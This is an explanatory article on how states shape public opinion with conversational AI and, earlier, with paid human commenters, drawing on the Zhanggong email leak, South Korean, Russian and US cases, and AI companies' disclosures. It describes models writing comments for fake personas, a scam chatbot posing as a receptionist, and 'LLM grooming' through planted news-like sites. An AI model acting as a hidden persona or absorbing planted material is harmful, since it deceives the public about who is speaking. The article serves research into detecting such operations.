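# State use of conversational AI to shape public opinion, and how it is detected

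## What does it mean for a state to shape opinion with conversational agents?

State use of conversational AI to shape public opinion covers attempts by a government, or by people working on its behalf, to change what a population thinks through software that can hold a conversation. Some of this happens openly, as when a ministry puts a chatbot on its website, and some happens secretly, through social media accounts that look like those of ordinary people. Governments have paid or ordered people to post online as private citizens since before this software existed. The best-known example is China's fifty-cent posts, comments that people publish at the direction of Chinese authorities while appearing to be ordinary users. A language model can now write such comments and answer the people who reply to them.

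### Language models, agents and personas

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developer trains it on an enormous body of writing, from which it learns detailed statistical patterns in how people write, from how they spell to how they argue. Given some text, the model calculates which word or fragment is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats until the answer is complete. Further training makes it follow instructions and hold a conversation. Some developers run their models only on servers they control, where they can see what customers ask for. Others release open-weight models, which means anyone can download the parameters, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, and run the model privately without the developer seeing how they use it.

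A conversational agent is software built on a language model that exchanges messages with people. The model alone keeps no record of a chat. The surrounding software stores the earlier messages, sends them to the model with each new one, adds any standing instructions, and delivers the model's reply. The same model can therefore serve as the assistant on a tax office's website or write for a Facebook account that looks like an ordinary person's.

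That second account needs a persona, an invented identity with a name, a history and a writing style, under which an operator or a model posts. Suppose a government wants to build a dam that would flood a farming valley. Its persona might be "Marta", a retired schoolteacher from a town downstream who complains about the buses, follows the local football club and thinks the dam will bring jobs. Ten years ago a clerk would have had to write Marta's posts, but now a model can write them from a paragraph of instructions describing her.

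Automated accounts are not new either. Woolley explains in *Bots and Computational Propaganda* that "bot" covers many kinds of automated software, from programs that index the web to impostor accounts on Twitter. The simplest political bots repost, follow, press "like", or publish a stock phrase when a keyword turns up. Suppose a farmer writes under a pro-dam post: "My mother is 81 and has never lived anywhere else. Where does she go?" A scripted bot repeats its slogan or does nothing. An agent running Marta's account replies to the farmer with some sympathy, mentions the compensation scheme and asks which village the family lives in. Because the software has kept the exchange, Marta can ask a month later how the mother is getting on. According to Woolley, even the most sophisticated social bots before modern language models were poor at emotion, humour and sarcasm, which made them easier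 to spot than accounts that mixed automation with human work. Current models handle all three well enough for ordinary conversation.

The software's share of the work varies widely. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of automation. At the first, people use a model to draft, translate or vary messages that they then post themselves. At the second, many accounts keep distinct identities, but people still direct them. At the third, the agents change their messages or targets in response to engagement, with less supervision. At the fourth, which the paper treats as speculative, they also revise the campaign's intermediate goals. The upper levels correspond to what researchers call an AI swarm, in which many AI-run personas with lasting identities pursue a shared goal and adapt to responses with little human control.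 Even ten thousand accounts reposting one text on a timetable would be a botnet rather than a swarm. An earlier paper with the same lead author, *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025), contrasts swarms with older coordinated campaigns, which relied on repetition, manual scheduling and rigid scripts.

### Three ways a state can use them

Hidden personas in public discussions are the use closest to the older practice. The dam ministry runs two hundred personas, including Marta, in local groups, under news articles and in the replies to opposition politicians. None of them mentions the ministry, so residents think they are hearing from neighbours. The deception hides an interested party and makes one view look more common than it is. This appearance of agreement may matter more than any argument Marta offers, since Schroeder and colleagues argue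 in the 2025 paper that people adjust their opinions more to what their peers seem to think than to evidence.

A government can also shape opinion with a chatbot it openly runs. For example, a ministry puts an assistant on its own website, and a resident asks how much land the reservoir will cover and when payments begin. She gets an answer in her own language. She knows she is talking to a machine run by the government, but not what instructions it has. The ministry may have told it to leave out the engineers' doubts about the valley's geology, or to turn every question about the protests into one about jobs. Deciding when such a service becomes manipulation takes separate tests, and an honest label settles only part of the question.

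In the remaining case the state runs no agent. A student in the capital asks the general-purpose chatbot on her phone, a private company's product, whether the dam is a good idea. The answer depends on the model's training text and, if the chatbot searches the web, on the pages it finds. The ministry can influence both. It might set up dozens of news-like sites that carry the same favourable stories, hoping that models will absorb them in training or retrieve them when answering. Researchers call this LLM grooming. The ministry may not need to target the models. In the paper on African countries, Schroeder and colleagues point out that governments with tight control over their domestic media are already better placed to shape the material that enters training collections. A government can also press companies in its jurisdiction, by law or informally, to change what their chatbots will answer.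 The student knows she is talking to a machine, but has no particular reason to think the ministry influenced the reply.

### Overlapping names

Researchers, companies and governments have many names for the hidden uses. Woolley lists half a dozen near-synonyms and adds that there are many more. Four terms come up often, and they overlap because each describes a different feature of what may be the same campaign.

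A covert influence operation is an organised attempt to shape opinion or politics that hides who is behind it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) uses nearly the same definition, but also counts attempts that hide the actor's intentions. Neither definition requires social media, automation or falsehood.

Astroturfing is organised messaging made to look like the spontaneous views of ordinary people. It is named after a brand of artificial grass because it imitates grassroots opinion. *Digital astroturfing in politics* (Kovic, Rauchfleisch and colleagues) describes the online form as top-down activity that mimics bottom-up activity by autonomous individuals. *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* (Schoch, Keller and colleagues, 2022) adds that the accounts need not be automated or spread false claims. The disguised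 identity and hidden motive are what deceive the audience, so Marta could post only accurate figures about the dam and still be astroturf.

Computational propaganda is the use of automation, algorithms and data to spread political messages online. The Oxford Internet Institute's *What is computational propaganda?* limits the term to the purposeful distribution of misleading information, but also includes human curation.

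The term "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" comes from platform enforcement and roughly means groups of accounts acting together while misleading others about who they are. Meta, the company behind Facebook, uses it to decide what to remove. *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* (2019) explained that the company acts on behaviour, regardless of who the actors are or what they write, and that its rules cover foreign and domestic, state and non-state activity. An earlier version of Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* policy required that the operators primarily seek to manipulate public debate. The current version requires only a sophisticated operation centred on false identities, plus efforts to evade detection or appear authentic, so an elaborate scam might qualify under a literal reading. Elsewhere, Meta still describes the term as covering covert influence operations aimed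 at public debate, so its usage is not quite settled.

The word "inauthentic" matters because people also coordinate for good reasons. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (2024), a survey of the research, deliberately includes legitimate collective action and finds little agreement on what coordination means. Valley residents who agree to post under the same hashtag are coordinating, but they are who they claim to be.

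The four terms cover different cases in the dam example. If the ministry uses a language model to post as two hundred invented neighbours, all four apply. If twenty clerks write the posts instead, the other three still apply but computational propaganda becomes a doubtful fit, though the Oxford page does count paid commentators among the typical strategies of computational propaganda. A bot that the governing party openly runs in its own name to post hourly statistics is computational propaganda in the broad sense, but none of the other terms apply. The news-like sites built for chatbots to find are a covert influence operation if they hide the ministry's involvement. But astroturfing fits them badly because they imitate journalists, and a social media company may never have any accounts to remove. The official chatbot carries the state crest, so the terms that depend on concealment don't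 apply to it, however slanted its answers are.

### How close the state stands

The claim that a state ran an influence campaign can describe quite different arrangements. In the most direct, an agency's own employees write the instructions, run the accounts and report to a superior. In another, a ministry hires a communications firm to improve public feeling about a dam, and the firm decides on the personas, perhaps through a subcontractor the minister has never heard of. In a third, a loosely aligned group such as a patriotic youth club runs fake accounts on its own initiative and receives a grant, a friendly word from an official, or nothing.

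*Troops Trolls and Troublemakers* (2017), an inventory of organised social media manipulation, lists five organisational forms: government bodies, politicians and parties, private contractors, volunteers and paid citizens. In their summary of it, Bradshaw and Howard describe a move over time from military units towards strategic communication firms working under government contract. They also note that the earliest reports of governments nudging opinion this way concerned democracies, so regime type is a poor guide to who does it.

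The further a government moves a campaign's work from its own offices, the less it knows about what it is getting, but the more easily it can deny involvement. Schoch and colleagues describe a campaign's organisers as principals and the people they hire as agents, in the economist's sense of someone who acts for another and may cut corners when nobody is watching. The European Union's diplomatic service, the EEAS (2026), sees outsourcing through opaque networks as a way for states to extend their reach and keep that deniability. Outsiders have the most trouble judging the groups furthest from the government, because a group that repeats the government's line may be taking orders or money, or may simply agree with it, and the posts look the same in all these cases.

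Foreign and domestic campaigns raise the same issues, though institutions often treat them separately. The EEAS uses the term "foreign information manipulation and interference" for manipulative, intentional and coordinated behaviour by states, non-state actors and their proxies, most of it not illegal. The term fits an anti-dam Marta invented by a neighbouring country that wants the river for itself, but it fits the ministry's pro-dam Marta only awkwardly, although residents are deceived in the same way. Meta calls interference foreign when the operators are in a different country from their audience. Read literally, this would exclude a campaign that a foreign government ran through a firm inside the target country, though Meta's ban on coordinated inauthentic behaviour would still apply. Meta once had a category for operations attributable to any government, foreign or domestic, but its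 current policy no longer lists it.

### Four questions to keep apart

News about such campaigns often treats several claims as one, though they need different evidence. If an AI company finds that a customer asked its model for three hundred comments in the voice of a retired schoolteacher, that establishes that someone produced the text. Finding out whether anyone posted it takes a further search on the platforms. Technical feasibility proves even less. In October 2026, Schroeder and colleagues judged that the components of fully autonomous swarms were advancing fast, but found no clear evidence of such swarms running influence operations at scale.

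View counts are a weak guide to whether a campaign reached real people, because many of the views may come from the operation's own accounts. Analysts therefore look for spread beyond those accounts, which the Breakout Scale rates from 1 to 6.

Reach, in turn, is weak evidence that minds changed. If support for the dam rises three points in a month, the personas may have caused it, or a drought may have. Finding out which requires a comparison with similar people who never encountered the personas, and that is hard to get outside an experiment. The campaign may also not have aimed to persuade. The Oxford Internet Institute's list of purposes includes distracting people from damaging news and creating confusion, and a campaign could do either without changing anyone's view of the dam.

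Attribution means establishing which person, company or government is behind an operation. Investigators can often show that a set of accounts belongs together long before they can name an owner. The EEAS uses the term "information manipulation set" for the digital footprint of a persistent activity that presumably has a single source, and warns against confusing this footprint with the actor, who may remain unknown. The evidence may also identify an intermediary but not the sponsor. Payment records might lead from Marta to a marketing firm whose clients include both the ministry and a cement company that stands to earn far more from the dam.

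## How did governments organise online commenting before language models, and did it work?

Before language models, a government that wanted to pose as its own citizens needed people to write the comments, and those people left records. Most of what researchers know for certain comes from leaked emails in China, court files in South Korea, and former officials who talked to reporters in the United States. The most detailed records cover a single Chinese district.

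### One propaganda office's emails

Zhanggong is an urban district of about 470,000 people in Jiangxi province, in south-eastern China. In December 2014 an anonymous blogger published two years of emails to its Internet Propaganda Office, along with some that the office had sent. Journalists picked out a few examples, but nobody had gone through most of the archive, which was a jumble of screenshots, spreadsheets and attachments. King, Pan and Roberts (2017) analysed it for *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, using hand coding and automated text extraction. They found 2,341 emails, about half of which contained fifty-cent posts, and recovered 43,757 of these posts.

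The emails contained the posts because commenters had sent in copies to claim credit for finished assignments. This gave the researchers a list of known government posts. Earlier scholars had tried to spot government commenters by how their posts read, with no known cases to check their guesses against.

King and colleagues traced all but 281 of the posts to more than 200 government offices in the district, whereas much of the earlier literature had described ordinary citizens paid by the post. "Fifty cents" refers to the rumoured fee. The propaganda office wrote about a fifth of the posts, and the rest came from offices such as the bureau of commerce, the tax bureau, the sports bureau, the district court and village offices. The researchers found no sign of extra pay, and guess that commenting was either part of the job or counted in performance reviews. They also looked for automation and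 concluded that a person had written each post.

### What the commenters wrote

King and colleagues sorted posts into five categories. Cheerleading covers patriotism, inspirational slogans and gratitude to revolutionary heroes (one complete post is "I love China"). Non-argumentative praise or suggestions covers approval of something specific, such as a housing programme, that doesn't answer anyone. Factual reporting covers announcements, such as that a motorway will be toll-free over a holiday. Argumentative praise or criticism takes a side in a dispute. The last category is taunting of foreign countries.

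They first applied the scheme to posts by people whom other users had accused of being fifty-cent commenters. About two thirds of those posts were argument or taunting, which is what most journalists and academics believed real fifty-cent posts contained. They then coded a random sample of 200 posts from the leaked emails, and none fell into either category.

| Posts examined | Cheerleading | Praise without argument | Factual reporting | Argument | Taunting |
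|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors accused by other users (128 posts) | 5% | 22% | 8% | 36% | 29% |
| Leaked emails (43,757 posts) | about 80% | 14% | small | near 0 | near 0 |
| Everything on 498 Weibo accounts named in the emails (167,977 posts) | 51% | 23% | 20% | 6% | near 0 |
| Suspected commenters in Zhanggong (22,702 posts) | 57% | 22% | 16% | near 0 | 4% |
| Suspected commenters in 100 other counties | 64% | 9% | 18% | 4% | 4% |

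The first row was coded by hand. The other shares come from a statistical method that estimates the proportions directly, without labelling each post, because a classifier can be accurate and still get a proportion badly wrong. For example, if 3% of posts argue with someone and a program labels every post as not arguing, it is right 97% of the time, but its estimate of the share that argue is 0%.

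The lower rows address objections. Commenters might have reported only their cheerful posts to the office and argued with critics without reporting it. To check, the researchers downloaded everything the accounts named in the emails had published on Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter. Cheerleading fell to about half of posts, and argument rose only to 6%.

Zhanggong might also be unusual because it belonged to one of the Communist Party's early base areas. To test this, King and colleagues had to identify commenters elsewhere without any emails. They collected the accounts that had commented on or forwarded posts by a county government's Weibo account, and kept those with ten or fewer followers. Among the known commenters, accounts that fit this profile posted much the same mix of content as the others. The researchers then used this method in Zhanggong and in 100 counties drawn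 at random from the 1,338 that organised their propaganda departments in the same way.

Some real people with few followers presumably fit that profile too. To check, the team posed as ordinary users and privately messaged a sample of the suspects. The message complimented a comment and asked, roughly, whether its author had experience in "public opinion guidance management" or online commenting, which are the government's own terms. The team sent the same question to commenters named in the emails, and to random users who had more than ten followers and did not interact with government accounts. Among the suspects, 59% said yes, compared with 57% of the known commenters and 19% of the random users. King and colleagues conclude that practically all of the suspects were commenters, because they said yes about as often as the known commenters did.

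This is good evidence that the rule finds many government commenters, though probably weaker than the paper suggests. Only 6.5% of people replied. The team kept the sample sizes secret to protect respondents, so outsiders can't work out how many ordinary people could be among the 59%. The random users also differed from the suspects in the most important way, because none of them commented on government pages. A retired resident who enjoys commenting on the county's announcements might well claim some "online commenting experience", as nearly one in five of the random users did.

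### From one district to 448 million posts

The article's best-known number is its estimate that the Chinese government fabricates about 448 million posts a year. The calculation has four steps.

1. The archive contains 30,215 posts from one 365-day period, beginning in February 2013.
2. The rule found 1,031 suspect accounts in Zhanggong, and only 202 of them appear in the emails. If total posts exceed the leaked posts in the same ratio, the district produced 30,215 × 1,031 ÷ 202 = 154,216 posts.
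3. At the national urban rate of internet use, 62%, Zhanggong has about 290,000 internet users, so commenters wrote 0.531 posts per user. Multiplying by the number of internet users in Jiangxi gives 10.65 million posts for the province.
4. Dividing 10.65 million by the province's internet users and multiplying by China's 617.58 million gives 448 million.

The last two steps should cancel out because both use the number of internet users in Jiangxi, but step three implies about 20 million users and step four divides by 14.68 million. This raises the rate from 0.531 posts per user to 0.7255, and the article gives no reason for the change. Using one count throughout gives a total of about 328 million.

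The second step matters as much. If half of the 829 accounts missing from the emails belonged to genuine residents, the published total would fall from 448 million to about 268 million, or to just under 200 million with the consistent user count. The hundred-county sample doesn't help, because it was used to test what commenters write and not how much, so the estimate of national volume depends on data from one district. King and colleagues say they cannot calculate formal margins of error, and they publish their assumptions so that others can change them.

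They also state that about one in 178 posts on commercial social media is fabricated. They get this figure by dividing some 80 billion commercial posts by all 448 million fabricated ones, but they estimate that more than half of the fabricated posts appear on government websites. Counting only the 212 million on commercial sites gives roughly one in 380. None of this undermines the broad finding that a very large operation existed, but the evidence allows little more precision than "hundreds of millions" of fabricated posts a year.

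### Distraction, or a job to get through?

The leaked posts came in bursts. More than 18,000 praising revolutionary martyrs appeared around Qingming, the April festival when people tend family graves. Another 3,500 came in early May 2014, just after an explosion at a railway station in Urumqi. Another burst came on a day following riots in Shanshan, Xinjiang. At half past five that day, the district sent round an email identifying the riots as terrorism. By eight o'clock it had told the city it had created hundreds of posts, on subjects such as local economic development and President Xi Jinping's "China Dream" slogan.

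King and colleagues infer that the Chinese government's organised comments are meant to distract. They argue that Chinese leaders tolerate complaints, which help them judge local officials, but fear discussions that might lead to protests. Many cheerful posts on unrelated subjects may help an angry discussion fade, whereas arguing would prolong it. In Harvard Magazine's *China’s Social-Media Smoke Screen*, King compared this to ending a family quarrel by suggesting going out for ice cream.

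The content of the posts is well established, but the motive is an inference, as the paper acknowledges. The Qingming burst makes up about two fifths of the archive, and a propaganda office might be expected to praise martyrs on a day for honouring the dead whether or not it feared a protest. The paper responds that Qingming has a history of protest and that provincial authorities issue notices calling for extra vigilance around it, but the timing fits both explanations.

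In *Manufacturing Consent in Cyberspace*, Han (2015) gives a more mundane explanation: commenters write bland praise because nobody rewards them for anything better. Han read Chinese forums for at least an hour on most days between 2009 and 2013, interviewed student commenters and forum managers, and gathered recruitment notices and leaked instructions. Changsha, the city with the earliest known scheme, offered 600 yuan a month plus 0.5 yuan a post in 2004, while one website in Hengyang capped earnings at 100 yuan a month. Training could be as basic as how to register an account and reply to a thread. Some students got the job because they knew the person who was leaving it.

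Hengyang's 2008 campaign to "liberate thinking" is a fair example of the work. The city's propaganda officials ordered commenters to write 1,000 replies to a single forum thread, divided the quota among counties and bureaus, and later told each commenter to contribute at least 60. The commenters posted 1,115 replies, all but 25 of them between 22 September and 2 November. After eight days with no replies, 23 arrived within an hour. Han found little sign that anyone else took part. Speaking about a separate event, a local official admitted that one aim in calling up commenters was to win recognition from superiors. Han concludes that many commenters are really writing for their superiors.

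An observer reading forums, as Han did, notices the clumsy commenters and misses any good ones, a weakness the leaked emails avoid. The two studies still agree on what most of the posts are like, but they differ over whom the posts are for, and the Zhanggong archive contains evidence for both sides. The posts came in bursts after riots, which suggests they were aimed at the public. But commenters sent in copies for credit, and more than half of the traceable posts appeared on government websites, which suggests they were aimed at superiors. King and colleagues consider this second explanation and reply that routine propaganda would not cluster so often around moments of possible unrest.

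Han also disagrees with King and colleagues about how much China's leadership directs online commenting. Han thinks local offices copy one another without a central plan. King and colleagues point to a meeting in February 2014 at which Xi called for better guidance of online opinion. Commenters in Zhanggong, who had been opening about eight social media accounts a month, opened 156 that month. Both could be right if the practice began locally and the leadership took it up later.

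One of Han's examples does not fit the distraction theory well. In 2013, during the trial of Bo Xilai, a former member of the Communist Party's Politburo, nearly all of the 396 comments under one news report praised the proceedings, and accounts from opposite ends of the country posted the same sentence. These commenters filled a controversial subject with agreement, without changing the subject or arguing with anyone. Han identified them from their language and posting habits, not from a leak, so the example is only suggestive.

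Government commenters may be more common on news sites than on Weibo. Miller (2016), in *Automated detection of Chinese Government astroturfers using network and social metadata*, analysed 70 million comments on 19 popular Chinese news websites and attributed about 15% of them to government commenters. The method looks for traces of the commenters' working routines instead of judging what they wrote, and it recognised posts from a leaked set with up to 94.1% accuracy. This accuracy on known commenters doesn't show how many genuine readers the method flags by mistake. Still, 15% is so far above one in 380 that a person who reads comments under the news could meet government commenters daily, while someone browsing Weibo might seldom notice one.

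The popular image of the combative fifty-cent commenter probably comes partly from a group that Han describes in *Defending the Authoritarian Regime Online*, people who call themselves the "voluntary fifty-cent army". They argue with the government's critics without pay, apparently out of conviction, and other users assume that someone ordered it. King and colleagues looked into a handful of people accused of being fifty-cent commenters and found a comedian, a lawyer and a former chief economist of the World Bank, none of whom was likely to be one.

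### South Korea, Russia and the United States

South Korea's intelligence service ran an aggressive online campaign around the December 2012 presidential election. Days before the vote, an opposition politician found one of its agents working in an off-site office. The agent locked herself in for more than 40 hours and deleted over 180 files, but prosecutors recovered emails listing Twitter accounts, passwords and the names of the agents responsible. Techdirt's *South Korean Spy Agency Allegedly Tried To Influence Presidential Vote* (2013) quotes a New York Times report of the prosecutors' claim that agents had posted more than 1.2 million messages to help the conservative candidate, Park Geun-hye, who won.

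Keller, Schoch and colleagues (2019), in *Political Astroturfing on Twitter*, searched a 10% sample of tweets from June to December 2012 for the accounts listed in the court papers, which give 1,008 names belonging to 716 accounts. They found 702 of the names, which had posted about 195,000 of the sample's 75 million Korean tweets. The accounts posted during office hours and went quiet at weekends, when other users were busiest. Agents met each day to receive their tasks, then went to internet cafés to post. They were ordered to attack liberal candidates, stir up the issue of North Korea and draw attention away from bad news about Park's party. Chinese government posts, such as Martyrs' Day greetings, were very different, so the Chinese style isn't what governments do in general.

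The supervision was similar to Hengyang's, though. Agents reported how many tweets they had sent and how many followers they had gained. Nobody seems to have rewarded them for inventing believable people, and about 45,000 of their roughly 100,000 original tweets also appeared on other accounts in the campaign. Keller and colleagues explain this with principal-agent theory. Supervisors can easily count posts, but judging their quality takes effort, so staff focus on quantity.

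Without leaked documents to work from, Stukal, Sanovich and colleagues (2022) studied Russian bots through their posts. For *Why Botter*, they collected about 32 million tweets on Russian politics from 2015 to 2018. They trained software on accounts that people had labelled as human or automated, then used a second program to sort the bots by political leaning. They confidently classified 1,516 bots as pro-government. The method catches relatively unsophisticated bots and may miss any that could fool the human labellers. One easily spotted bot, called Yermolay, had posted over 12,000 tweets, mostly resembling news headlines, to six followers.

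Stukal and colleagues examined whether the bots responded more to street protests or to opposition activity online. Each bot posted about one extra tweet on average on the 24 days when 15 opposition and independent media accounts posted at least five times their usual volume. On days with street protests of at least 1,000 people, the increase was about a quarter of a tweet. The researchers conclude that the bots served mainly to stop the opposition from dominating online discussion, and less to keep people off the streets. The extra output was small, at about 1,500 tweets across the whole set on a busy opposition day, although the set includes only the bots that the software could identify with confidence.

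The study doesn't claim that the Russian government ran the bots. Politicians and businesspeople can run them to show loyalty, and regional officials can use them to inflate the activity figures that Moscow asks for. "Pro-government" here describes only what the bots posted. Only 27% of the bots in Russian political discussion favoured the government, while 24% leaned towards its opponents.

*Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024), a Reuters investigation by Chris Bing and Joel Schechtman, described how the US military used fake accounts posing as Filipinos to discredit Chinese vaccines, masks and test kits during the COVID-19 pandemic. Reuters identified at least 300 accounts on Twitter (now X) that matched former officials' descriptions of the operation. Almost all were created in the summer of 2020, and many used a Tagalog slogan meaning "China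 is the virus". The campaign ran from the spring of 2020 to mid-2021 and spread to other regions, where accounts suggested to Muslims that the vaccines might contain pork products. A senior defence official acknowledged to Reuters that the military had secretly disparaged China's vaccine in developing countries.

By the same standards as the other cases, this was a covert state influence operation, aimed at a foreign public and carried out through invented citizens. It arguably had the greatest potential for harm of the four, because anyone it persuaded might have gone without a vaccine. It is unknown whether it persuaded anyone. Filipinos' trust in vaccines had already fallen sharply after a 2017 controversy over a dengue vaccine, so low uptake in 2021 doesn't show whether the operation had an effect.

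It is harder to say how common such campaigns were. The Oxford Internet Institute's inventory counted 28 countries with organised social media manipulation in its first edition, in 2017, and 81 in the 2020 edition, *Industrialized Disinformation*. Its researchers searched news reports for evidence that a government agency or political party had manipulated opinion on social media, then checked the results against other literature and with country experts. The inventory counts a country whether it has one party with a few fake accounts or a national programme with thousands of staff. Because the count depends on what journalists found and published, some of the increase probably reflects closer reporting after 2016, and countries where journalists are afraid to publish may be missing.

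### Did anyone change their mind?

None of the studies so far measures what readers thought. Keller and colleagues come closest by measuring influence on Twitter, including how often other people retweeted the agents' messages. They found a limited impact, and much of the retweeting took place among the campaign's own accounts. They call the campaign close to a best case for its organisers, with professional staff, ample resources and a polarised public that suspected nothing. But retweet counts don't show how people voted, and a person can believe a message without retweeting it.

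The best evidence on whether such campaigns change attitudes concerns the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company whose employees posed as Americans on social media around the 2016 US presidential election. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter in the 2016 US election*, surveyed nearly 1,500 Americans more than once during the election campaign and linked their answers to what had appeared in their Twitter feeds. Just 1% of users accounted for 70% of exposure to the Russian posts, and exposure was concentrated among strong Republicans. Posts by news media and politicians far outnumbered the Russian ones. The study found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting.

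Bail, Guay and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact on the political attitudes and behaviors of American Twitter users in late 2017*, followed 1,239 Republicans and Democrats for a month. They found that interacting with the agency's accounts had no substantial effect on any of six measures of political attitudes and behaviour. The people most likely to interact with the accounts were heavy Twitter users with a strong interest in politics and like-minded contacts. This may explain the result, because such people have mostly made up their minds already.

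Null results like these rule out large effects on the people studied, but not small ones. Suppose researchers ask 1,500 people once about the dam, and half of them have seen the ministry's personas. Chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to five percentage points between the two halves, so a real effect of one or two points could go unnoticed. Asking the same people twice, as both American studies did, helps a lot because researchers can account for what each person thought beforehand. Even so, an effect too small for a survey to detect could matter in a close election, if it existed.

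The results also may not apply elsewhere. They concern one foreign company's posts on one platform, in a country with a loud and competitive press. A Chinese reader for whom 15% of the comments under the news come from officials is in a different position, and so is a Filipino deciding whether to accept an unfamiliar vaccine. People generally have firmer views about presidential candidates than about a new medicine. Current evidence gives reason to doubt that the Russian company changed many American votes, but it doesn't show that covert commenting never persuades anyone.

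### Measuring distraction

If King and colleagues are right that China's government posts comments to distract people, surveys of attitudes would miss the effect. For example, farmers opposed to a dam might use their town's community page to announce a march, and clerks at the dam ministry might post three hundred cheerful messages about a football club's anniversary that evening, pushing the announcement out of sight. If forty people missed it and stayed at home, the clerks would have got what they wanted, even if a survey a month later found support for the dam unchanged.

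Testing whether the posts distracted people would require data on what people were talking about, how long each subject lasted and, ideally, how many people attended protests. King and colleagues did not have such data and say they cannot measure how distracting the posts were. Stukal and colleagues can show when bots became more active, which is a clue to their owners' aims, but not whether the bots drew attention away from the opposition's posts.

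Using a leaked list of accounts, Anton Sobolev found in a 2018 study that paid pro-government commenters in Russia can divert critical discussions away from politically charged issues, according to a summary by Stukal and colleagues. This effect is difficult to establish because commenters choose which threads to join. If they join the angriest threads, those threads may calm down on their own, and the commenters will seem to have caused it. If they join threads that are just becoming angry, they will seem ineffective even when they helped. Researchers need to compare these threads with similar ones that the commenters left alone, and they need a convincing explanation for why the commenters did so. Evidence that a conversation moved away from politics for an evening also doesn't establish that fewer people protested.

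Organised commenting may also harm the government in a way that neither kind of test measures. Han found that once Chinese internet users knew about fifty-cent commenters, they began to treat any opinion favourable to the government as paid work, and sincere supporters complained that the label silenced them. In April 2010, an audience member at a Beijing university threw a wad of fifty-cent notes in the face of a deputy propaganda chief from Yunnan province during his talk, which delighted other internet users.

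## What have states been caught using language models for?

Since 2024, companies that run language models have published accounts of influence operations they found among their own customers. Like the Zhanggong emails, these accounts show outsiders how such operations work internally, but some of their claims are better supported than others. A company can read what a customer typed and what the model wrote back, and its investigators can sometimes find the same text in public. They mostly depend on what the customer told the model, often while drafting a memo for a boss, for other details such as how many colleagues the customer has and whether the campaign worked.

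OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has published the most on this. Its first report on influence operations came out in May 2024 and covered groups in Russia, China, Iran and Israel that had added language models to their existing tools. The company had not yet seen its models enable any new kind of attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its tools were used in foreign influence campaigns* (2024).

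### Writing and translating comments

The best-documented use is close to the work clerks used to do. In 2024, Spamouflage, a long-running Chinese network of fake accounts, used OpenAI's models to write posts in Chinese, English, Japanese and Korean, research media and debug code, according to Axios. For an office whose staff read only Chinese, the translation may matter more than the writing, because without it they could reach Japanese or Korean audiences only through hired translators or clumsy software.

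In 2025 OpenAI disclosed a Chinese operation that it nicknamed "Sneer Review". According to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it disrupted at least 10 malicious AI campaigns* (2025), the operators used ChatGPT to write critical comments in Chinese about Reversed Front, a Taiwanese board game about resisting the Chinese Communist Party. Neowin's *OpenAI exposes secret propaganda campaigns tied to multiple countries* reports that they also generated replies to their own posts to make it look as if people were arguing about the game. Another China-linked group posted about the South China Sea, mostly on X. OpenAI found that this group's operators asked the model to find niche blogs and less regulated forums in Europe, America and South-East Asia, which suggests they were looking for other places to post.

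The same methods appear in domestic politics. OpenAI's *Operation “High Five”* (2025) traced a campaign supporting Philippine President Bongbong Marcos to Comm&Sense, a marketing company in the Philippines. Its staff gave ChatGPT social media posts about political events and asked it to suggest themes for replies. They then had it write comments of up to ten words on each theme, in English and in Taglish, a mix of Tagalog and English. Dozens of TikTok accounts posted the comments under videos on five channels that the operation ran, and Facebook accounts posted them under mainstream news reports. Most of the comments praised Marcos or criticised Vice-President Sara Duterte. OpenAI found at least thousands of them, none with more than single-digit likes, shares or replies. The report refers to a "presumed" client without naming one, so the payer could have been the president's office, his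 party or a wealthy supporter.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two Chinese groups that wrote for Americans. The first group's accounts posted comments on X claiming that AI data centres were raising household electricity bills, alongside links to genuine news stories. OpenAI thinks the operators probably belonged to a social media team at a private Chinese technology company that works for provincial governments. The second group mocked American tariffs in cartoons, with instructions to show President Trump and leave out Xi Jinping. One of its users called the accounts a "water army", a common Chinese term for accounts that flood a platform with comments. The users' vocabulary resembled that of China's public security system, but OpenAI could not establish which institution they worked for.

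The published evidence suggests that people in these campaigns asked for text in batches, which they or their software then posted. No one appears to have had the model run a whole conversation. Criminals have gone further. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam, very probably run from Cambodia, whose advertisements sent Indonesian men to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist. Human workers and automated software then continued the conversation on Telegram. A government could use much the same arrangement to persuade citizens, but none of these cases shows one doing so.

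### Inventing people and institutions

Language models can also make fake accounts more convincing by inventing people to go with them. STOIC, an Israeli commercial firm, used OpenAI's models in 2024 to create fictitious people and biographies for its fake accounts, as well as articles and comments for Instagram, Facebook and X, KQED reported. Meta banned the firm and sent it a cease-and-desist letter. OpenAI's evidence did not settle who had ordered the work. In June 2024, The New York Times reported that Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs had commissioned and paid for the campaign, which the ministry denied.

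The Chinese data-centre group invented personas of immigrants, students, mothers, clerks and investors living in the United States. It used some of them to write to a YouTuber, a former Chinese police officer now in America, and encourage criticism of US policy. OpenAI considers this a new tactic. If it had worked, the videos would have contained the YouTuber's sincere opinions, and the fake accounts would not have needed an audience of their own.

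Several Russian and Iranian campaigns invented experts and journalists. One of these experts, "Dr Manuel Godsin", supposedly held a doctorate from the University of Bergen and wrote about African politics for African news websites. OpenAI found 53 articles under Godsin's name, which mostly praised Russia and criticised Ukraine, Britain and the United States. It found no trace of Godsin in the university's library or Norway's national research archive. Godsin's photograph also appeared on a St Petersburg law student's profile on a Russian legal networking site. The ChatGPT user who wrote material for this campaign probably worked from Russia.

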